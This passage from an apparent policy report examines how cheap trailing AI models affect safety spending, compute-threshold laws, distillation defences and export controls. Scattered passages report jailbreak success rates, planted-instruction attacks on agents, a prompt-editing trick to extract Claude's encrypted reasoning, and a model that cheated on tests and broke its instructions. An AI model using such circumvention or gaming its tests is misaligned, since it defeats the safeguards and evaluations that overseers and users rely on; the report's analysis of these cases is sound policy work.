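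Losing customers has the same effect. If five of the ten firms switched to the open model, the safety work would bring in only $50. In this example, a provider still has a reason to invest in safety after cutting its prices, but not after losing half its customers. This is moderately reassuring because the big American developers' traffic on OpenRouter grew in 2026 even as their share fell.

The model also leaves out training costs. Suppose the provider must recover $200 of these from its ten customers. With no open-weight competitor, it takes in $600, spends $80 on safety and makes a profit. With an open-weight competitor worth $70, it takes in $250 and has $170 left after safety spending. That is less than the cost of training, so it wouldn't have trained its AI model. Cheap trailing models could therefore prevent some models from being built without reducing safety spending on those that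 are.

Even where the provider's investment is unchanged, firms that use the open model generally have less safety. A provider can use one set of examples for all its customers, while each user of open weights has to collect its own. In an example with β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and equal bargaining power, the other values are set so that a firm on its own wants ten units of safety. A provider with 320 subscribers would supply 20 units to each. A firm using open weights would choose ten and have twice the subscribers' accident costs per unit of output. If the provider had 40 subscribers or fewer, its customers would also have ten units.

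Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider passes it on in higher fees. In Tsoy's analysis, new liability raises investment if safety work can prevent most accidents, but can lower investment if its main effect is to make the business less profitable.

Tsoy's model covers toxicity, bad advice and similar failures, where customers already have a reason to pay for improvement, and excludes catastrophic risks. It supports the view that cheap trailing AI models needn't reduce ordinary product safety, but it provides no evidence about research on catastrophic risks, which is the kind of safety work most vulnerable to lower margins.

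### Drug companies and the next drug

Drug research responds to expected revenue, but estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the age of the American population, which raise demand for some kinds of drug and lower it for others. It found that when the potential market for a category grew by 1%, the number of new drugs entering it rose by about 4–6%. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found a far smaller response, of about 0.23%.

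*Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose?* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) found that a 10% rise in generics' share of a therapeutic market was associated with about 8% less early-stage research in that market. Total drug development stayed fairly stable because companies moved towards biologics, complex drugs made in living cells that were much harder for generic companies to copy.

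Both findings apply to spending on new AI capabilities, though the numbers should be treated with caution. When followers catch up in one area, developers will probably keep doing research and look for products that followers can't yet match, as Lambert expects them to do with agents.

Neither finding is much evidence about safety. A drug company can't launch a new medicine in the United States without trials that satisfy the FDA, so a company with less money runs fewer projects rather than skipping the safety trials. AI developers have more freedom to shorten their testing. Lower margins could therefore reduce safety work per AI model, even though the law largely prevents similar cuts for new medicines.

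### Drug quality under thin margins

Evidence on existing generics is closer to the safety question, because buyers often can't see how reliable a factory is. In *The Role of Government Reimbursement in Drug Shortages*, Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley (2017) studied a cut in what Medicare paid doctors and hospitals for the drugs they administered. Shortages then rose more for drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients and for those whose manufacturers' prices fell further. They argue that this happened because lower prices gave manufacturers less reason to invest in capacity and reliability.

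A manufacturer that installs a back-up production line pays for it every year, but its customers notice the benefit only when a rival's factory fails. Much AI safety work has the same problem. However, the study covers generic manufacturers with little room to cut other costs, so its findings apply more to hosts and trailing developers than to Anthropic.

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) found that generics made in India had 54% more reports of severe adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability and death, than matching generics made in the United States. Older generics, which have faced price competition the longest, accounted for the difference. This is consistent with cost pressure lowering quality. But the study compares places of manufacture, not profit margins, and differences in regulation or inspection could explain some of the gap.

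The closest parallel in AI to the study is the hosting of open-weight models. Companies that sell access to the same model can compress it to save money or configure it badly, and a buyer may not notice. Moonshot found that some hosts' versions of its Kimi K2 model made more mistakes when using tools, and in 2025 it published a test that compares hosts' versions with its own. Those faults affected performance, but a host could also remove safety filters without buyers noticing.

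### What developers spent in 2025 and 2026

There are no comparable public figures for each frontier developer's quarterly safety spending, safety staff or computing power used for safety research, so outsiders cannot test whether safety budgets moved with token prices. Even inside a company, it is unclear what counts as safety spending, because training a model to resist hijacking is both safety work and product development.

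The best-known figure on safety spending comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very powerful AI. Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount, and OpenAI broke up the team that month. DeepSeek's V3 didn't appear until December 2024, so competition from cheap Chinese models can't explain the shortfall.

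Testing time is easier to track, though the evidence is patchy. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, *Financial Times*, 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving some testers of its o3 model less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The article's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. The article appeared three months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, so cheap trailing models may have added to the pressure, but it gives no evidence that they did.

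OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was also incomplete, because the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly check the final version. The institute had found a way around all the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix.

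Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, an estimated 114 days after training Mythos. That is far longer than the o3 testers had, but the two figures can't establish a trend because they measure different things. The 114 days would include preparing the model for sale as well as any safety testing.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a formal safety commitment. Its 2023 policy had promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced that pledge with published goals and grades itself on them. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now pause only if there were a material catastrophic risk and it led the frontier.

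Under the new condition, the policy no longer calls for a pause if Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, however much money the company has. Anthropic made this change five months before the price cuts of July 2026, while its revenue was growing quickly. Price erosion is therefore a poor explanation for the change, and rivalry at the frontier is a better one.

OpenAI had adopted a similar condition in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax some requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither company's policy mentions token prices as a reason to do less on safety, and none of the known changes followed a price cut closely enough to suggest a connection. With so few observations, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

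The staff cost of safety research may be falling. Nolan quotes Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's models increasingly do its research, including safety research. A developer could then do more safety work with the same staff. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

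### Safety at the developers of trailing models

Developers of trailing models generally publish less about safety than the leading American companies, and their models have done worse in outside tests. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

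DeepSeek's own account is less stark. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, Guo and colleagues rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model did much better with DeepSeek's external risk-control system, which screens conversations. A company that downloads the weights doesn't get that protection unless it builds something similar, so the same model can be much safer with one host than with another.

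These tests are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released V4. They also suggest that distillation has transferred safety less well than capability. If so, the third row of the bargaining example is less of a concern for frontier developers and more of a concern for users.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain why some AI developers do worse on safety than others. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, DeepSeek and Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI also received a D, although they spend billions of dollars on computing power. The grades partly reward disclosure and reflect the institute's priorities. Even so, Meta's result shows that a rich company can neglect safety, and Anthropic had the joint top grade in a year when it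 was losing money.

Cheap trailing models may therefore affect safety mostly by changing which models people use. If a company moves its customer service from Claude to an open-weight model and adds no safeguards of its own, its customers can get a less secure product even though Anthropic's safety budget hasn't changed. The shift towards cheaper models on OpenRouter may already be having this effect. Some of the new traffic was probably work that nobody would have paid frontier prices for, so it may have added risk without replacing the use of a safer model.

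## Which models frontier-only rules reach

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws aimed at the most powerful AI models. Each law covers models based mainly on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The American laws add a revenue test. A trailing developer that trains efficiently and earns little can stay below both thresholds, even if its model can do what a regulated frontier model could do a few months earlier.

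### Four laws and two thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

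Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases it, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- summarise its risk assessments for each new model
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risk from models it uses internally.

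The state can fine only large developers. A smaller company above the compute threshold has legal duties but would pay no civil penalty for ignoring them.

New York's law now uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill applied only to models whose training compute had also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It had a separate test, with a cost threshold of $5 million, for models distilled from a frontier model. This was the only provision in any of these laws written with followers in mind. The final version dropped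 both tests.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or its number of business users.

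| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, or designation |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
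| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. All three define deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. The EU excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

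The rules also apply to foreign developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, wherever the developer is based. The EU Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, and providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

### Testing four Chinese developers

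Developers rarely publish their total training compute, but a standard approximation gives the pretraining part:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In most large open-weight models, they are only a small fraction of the total, which makes the models cheaper to train and run.

DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V4 Pro could plausibly have used three times as much compute as V3, which would put it at the EU threshold. It is much less likely to have used thirty times as much, which would put it at the American threshold.

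Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If a tenth of them are active, the model would have needed 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold and 520 trillion to reach the one in US state law. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which also counts, but it would take an enormous amount to reach the state threshold. GLM-5.3 is therefore very probably not a frontier model under state law, and it may be below the EU threshold as well.

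Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, K2, activated about 3% of its parameters. If K3 activates the same share, it would cross the EU threshold after training on about 19 trillion tokens, not far above the 15.5 trillion used to train K2, and the American threshold after around 190 trillion.

The revenue test is easier to apply to Z.ai because the company is listed in Hong Kong. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, revenue would be $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and Z.ai could first count as a large developer in 2029. To qualify in 2027, it would need almost fivefold growth in 2026. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July, so its small revenue doesn't mean it lacks money for compliance.

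Whether DeepSeek counts as "large" depends on its affiliates, because the laws add together the revenues of companies under common control. Its founder also controls High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and a fund's revenue can swing a lot from year to year. For example, an $8 billion fund that charges 1% of assets and 20% of profits would earn $560 million in a year when it gained 30%, but only $80 million in a year without profits. DeepSeek could therefore move in and out of the "large" category because of the stock market.

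| Developer | Above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | State laws | EU systemic-risk rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Very probably not | No | Outside | Uncertain |
| Moonshot | Probably not | Not published | Probably outside | Probably covered |
| DeepSeek | Probably not | Depends on High-Flyer | Probably outside | Uncertain |
| Alibaba | Not published | Yes, by a wide margin | Fully covered if a model passes the compute test | Probably covered |

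Training compute matters more than revenue in determining whether the main state duties apply. Even if Z.ai's revenue rose tenfold, those duties wouldn't apply until it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Of these four developers, Alibaba is the most likely to be fully covered by the state laws. It has also stopped publishing the weights of its newest flagship model.

Distillation, which trains a model on a teacher model's answers, lowers the compute count further. The laws count the operations that go into a developer's own model, and their wording doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

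Companies that use trailing models mostly fall outside the rules too. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used enough computing power in training to cross the threshold. An American host that downloads GLM-5.3 and sells access to it hasn't trained anything. Neither a host nor a company that lightly retrains an open-weight model takes on a frontier developer's duties.

### Where enforcement would fail

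If Moonshot trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations after earning $600 million the year before, it would legally owe California the same framework and reports as Anthropic. To enforce this, California's attorney general would have to sue a company in Beijing for at most $1 million per violation and then find assets to collect from. Alibaba would be easier to reach because it is listed in New York and does business in the United States.

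New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they deploy a frontier model in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is too little to deter a big company. A host would have a good defence against the penalty in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the Act doesn't define "large frontier model" and requires only large frontier developers to file. New York's clause has the same problem.

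The EU's fines are more serious. The alternative cap of €15 million is about a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, and the Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

However, a withdrawal order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China warn in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models that people can also adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without any sign of its origin. The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, though that equipment could at least be physically located.

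Regulators would also struggle to prove that a foreign model crossed the compute threshold. Published weights show a model's size, but not how many tokens it was trained on or how much reinforcement learning followed, so outsiders have to guess those figures if the developer stops publishing them.

### How capability slips below a fixed threshold

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why followers end up outside such rules in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better algorithms and cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect). They also let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model than before (the performance effect). Because the biggest spenders can train better models too, they usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Others then reach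 the same capabilities at lower cost.

Only better algorithms help a developer match a model while staying under a compute threshold, because cheaper chips lower the cost of training but not the number of operations. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold. The table shows when a developer could match that model without exceeding the threshold, based on the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI and MIRI.

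| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below the American threshold after | Below the EU threshold after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8× | 19 months | 46 months |
| 10× | 8 months | 20 months |
| 16× | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60× | 5 months | 11 months |

The EU's lower threshold covers a given capability for longer, but it also covers many more models that are no longer near the frontier. No fixed threshold avoids this trade-off, because the right level keeps changing.

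California anticipated this problem in SB 53, whose findings say that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may need further legislation. The Act also requires the Department of Technology to review the Act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But the review is meant to keep them focused on "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the threshold rises as frontier models grow, models at a given level of danger will fall below it even sooner.

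### Buying time, and the reply

Supporters of frontier-only rules can accept all of this and still argue that watching a handful of companies gives everyone else a warning, provided the frontier reaches every dangerous capability first. Governments and software companies can use the time before a capability spreads to fix weaknesses, build defences and decide how to respond. Pilz and colleagues similarly want the largest developers to evaluate their models for new risks and share what they learn, while governments prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

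Regulators can have more warning than the capability lag suggests, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose a company uses a model for three months before release, and a follower matches it five months after release. A regulator that learned of the capability on the first day of internal use would have eight months to prepare. Under a quarterly reporting schedule, it might learn three months later and have five months to prepare.

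That information also has to reach the people who can act on it. In California, the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must protect them from unauthorised access. New York lets its new AI office pass summaries to other government bodies. Neither law requires anyone to share the information with the companies that maintain vulnerable software.

The opposing argument is that a few months' warning is of little use if the rules then don't cover the widely available version. A criminal can use any model that is good enough and lacks effective safeguards, even if better ones exist. The number of possible sources is also growing. *Red Lines: Understanding the National Security Risks of China's Advanced AI*, a June 2026 report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights, and treats them as a serious threat to US security.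 Even perfect compliance by American companies would have no effect on those seven developers.

Both arguments can be right about different stages. Frontier-only rules are useful until a capability spreads to trailing models, after which they are nearly useless. Their value therefore depends on how long that spread takes and how people use the time. UK AISI estimated that the lag in cyber capabilities had fallen to between four and seven months by mid-2026.

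### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build complete cyberattacks without help. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. In August Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 and published its weights after two weeks of testing with selected security partners.

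The House committees' report says that an American developer found Zhipu's model comparable to Mythos Preview in building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Its foreword doesn't name the developer, but the description matches a post that Anthropic published on 29 September. That post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. In the trade press, Abdullahi (2026) was slightly more cautious than the committees, writing in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that the model "nears" Mythos Preview.

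Anthropic sells competing models and had an obvious interest in showing that its restrictions made sense and that Z.ai's release was reckless. But other evidence supports the main claim. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). In July, CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The set-ups may differ, so the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview shouldn't be treated as exact, but the jump from GLM-5.2 is too big to be explained by differences in measurement.

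Two government bodies also tested the model. In its September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview overall. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but also broke its instructions. Barry places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Counting back from August, this puts it level with the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It seems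 most likely that an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits within four or five months, but hadn't caught up in everything an attacker needs.

That is still much faster than scaling01's July forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview after about 11 months. The forecast was for general capability, and GLM-5.3 shows that a follower can catch up sooner in one dangerous area.

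Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, most of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, so even a careful developer can't guarantee how others will use a model once its weights are published.

Glasswing's participants used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is a real gain. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, so that number overstates how much protection users had gained by the time GLM-5.3 arrived.

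The open release also helped defenders. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities across 269 software projects, in tests that included Android, Windows and macOS. Small organisations that would never have got into Glasswing can now run similar checks themselves.

None of the four laws required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. Anthropic did so voluntarily, which allowed the months of preparation, so the case is better evidence for restricted release than for the laws as written. The state laws also cover cyberattacks poorly, because their definition of catastrophic risk includes them only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs each step might cause the same damage but fall outside that definition.

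Attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview, and the one they use may be several generations behind the frontier. The House committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

### The June 2026 limits

The US government restricted access to some frontier models in June 2026, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described at the time. The exact legal requirement is less clear. *China’s New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection*, an article on the trade site Cyber Security News, mentions in passing that Mythos was subject to American export controls. It doesn't specify whether developers needed permission before a release, had to choose their customers or only had to keep certain models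 from foreigners.

Whatever their terms, the restrictions didn't keep new flagships off the market for long. By early September, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 and OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month under a permissive licence, and anyone in the world could download it. American export controls can stop an American company from sending its model abroad, but they don't keep Chinese models out of the United States. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. China could impose limits of its own, and the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

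### What compliance costs

A deliberately high estimate of compliance costs suggests that frontier-only rules don't make frontier models noticeably more expensive, and so give little price advantage to the followers they leave out. The estimate assumes that a large developer hires 50 people at $600,000 each to write frameworks, assess risks and file reports, and spends another $10 million on audits, outside testers and state fees, for a total of $40 million a year.

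| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.06% |
| A company just above the state threshold | $500 million | 8% |
| Z.ai in 2025, if the rules applied | $105 million | 38% |

If Anthropic passed its whole compliance cost on to customers, Fable 5.2's output price would rise by about two cents, from $40 to $40.02 per million tokens. DeepSeek charges $3.96 or less, and compliance costs can't explain a gap of at least $36.

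The true extra cost is probably lower, because the leading developers published frameworks before the laws required them. The table is also a reasonable argument for the revenue threshold, because a small developer would need fewer staff than this but would still spend a much larger share of its income on the same paperwork.

State law doesn't impose a waiting period either. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. Testing delays can be expensive, but under these laws they are mostly the developer's own choice.

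Those choices can become binding, however, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, but it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under pressure from cheaper rivals, a developer might make fewer promises instead of breaking them, which would matter more than the cost of the paperwork.

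Safeguards can also send some business to followers, though only in a small part of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests. A legitimate security tester in a hurry might choose GLM-5.2 to avoid registering.

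The difference in treatment is sharper under the state laws because they exclude risks from public information only when it is available from a source other than an AI model. A frontier developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a free open-weight model would have given the same one.

### Generic drugs need approval too

Drug regulation applies to the product, whatever the size of the company. A generic manufacturer with $1 million in revenue needs FDA approval before it can sell in the United States, just as Pfizer does. The short approval route lets the generic maker skip the full trials, but the FDA still reviews the drug and the maker must still meet the agency's manufacturing standards.

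A drug law modeled on the state AI laws would look strange. It would require full safety reports only from companies with large research budgets and more than $500 million in revenue. Most generic makers would be exempt, because copying a drug takes little research.

In one respect, generic drug makers have a better case for lighter regulation than trailing AI developers do. Evidence about a brand-name drug's safety largely applies to an exact copy. But a trailing model can match a frontier model's abilities without matching its safeguards, so tests of Claude are of little use for predicting how GLM-5.3 will respond to a malicious request.

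Frontier models are still regulated less tightly than drugs, though. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, whereas the state laws mainly require frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents, and none of the four laws makes them wait for approval. Officials can also stop a shipment of unapproved drugs at the border, but anyone with an internet connection can download a model.

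## Proposals for rules and policies that take followers into account

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so policies on trailing models have to slow a follower before it publishes, change how people use its model afterwards, or prepare for the model's arrival. Most proposals so far are American and aim at Chinese developers. A few would apply to any model with dangerous abilities, whoever trained it.

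### Making models harder to copy

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

A model's reasoning, the working it writes before its answer, is the most valuable thing to copy. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a small open-weight model to solve school maths problems. The model solved 3% of them after training on questions and answers alone, and 52–55% after training on reasoning from commercial models. On a harder set, its score rose only from 11% to 12–16%.

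Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back at each turn so Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit earlier messages to make Claude decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now rejects a request if anything before the reasoning has changed. This check applies to every API account using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August.

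The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic also uses a screening program to block tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. The program has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to the site, which also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. Honest customers pay the same token price, though some have to rewrite their software. Distillers can still move to another company's model, so Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defences.

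### How much of the lag could this affect?

Epoch AI guesses, on weak evidence, that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less training compute. The efficiency trends discussed earlier give a rough way to turn that into months:

extra lag in months = 12 × log (saving lost) / log (yearly fall in compute needed)

| Saving that followers lose | Extra lag if compute needs fall 10× a year | Extra lag if they fall 60× a year |
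| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 2× | 3.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 3× | 5.7 months | 3.2 months |

The bottom row would probably require every frontier developer to shut distillers out completely. Even cutting the tokens they collect by 90% may not stop one campaign. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than twice that amount, and a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion. Teaching a model to work as an agent may take more data than distilling R1 did. Summaries of a model's reasoning are also useful to distillers. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

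Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* doubts that the benefit of distillation can easily be expressed as a time gap. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which a follower can't copy from Claude. Some followers may also have strengths of their own. A White House memo in April said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance, but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills.

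One to three extra months seems a reasonable guess, which would lengthen the average lag from the four months Epoch AI has measured since January to five to seven. That guess could be too low if the gains from distillation compound. Wildeford suggests in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that they do, because a distilled model also gives its developer a better starting point for the next one.

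A longer lag would have little effect on flagship prices, because frontier developers already undercut one another before open-weight models catch up. It would help more with safety by giving defenders extra time.

### Sanctions for copying

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself. Every AI lab distils models, and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so he thinks a ban would be unenforceable. He also expects that stopping the fraud would only slow Chinese labs.

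Full financial sanctions on Moonshot would probably raise the price of Kimi K3 in the United States. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to sell the model, and sanctions would stop American hosts from signing one. Anyone who has already downloaded the weights would keep them.

The best objection to sanctions is that they wouldn't keep a free model off the internet. Z.ai's place on the Entity List didn't stop it from releasing GLM-5.3, though financial sanctions would be tougher. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, has suggested that the developers' own defences reduce the need for government action.

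### Export controls once weights are public

An export control on a hosted model can cut off domestic users as well as foreign ones, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. American customers could still download Chinese models.

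Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese open-weight model, the plausible ones all come before publication: the chips that train it, the American models it learns from and the training data it uses.

Limits on chip sales would probably do the most to hold back followers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up a tenfold gap. Interconnects expects limits on chip sales to achieve far more than limits on distillation, because it is much easier to access a banned API than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek is the best counterexample. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls restrict Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still built highly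 competitive models by using its chips more efficiently.

Chip controls would affect the price of future trailing models more than that of existing ones, because American hosts can buy Nvidia's chips and run any weights that are already public.

Training data gets less attention. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) says that American firms are selling data to Chinese labs and that existing law could stop the sales. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China also found that American firms help supply this data. A ban would apply to those suppliers, who would lose customers, and Chinese labs could presumably pay for similar work elsewhere.

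Export controls on American open-weight models are harder to defend. Just Security warns that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. The controls would also not restrict Chinese models. More broadly, an August article in Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, and a July article in Lawfare rejects the idea that denying models to rivals keeps America ahead. These last two objections matter little if the aim is to gain a few more months for defence.

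### Disclosure and federal purchasing

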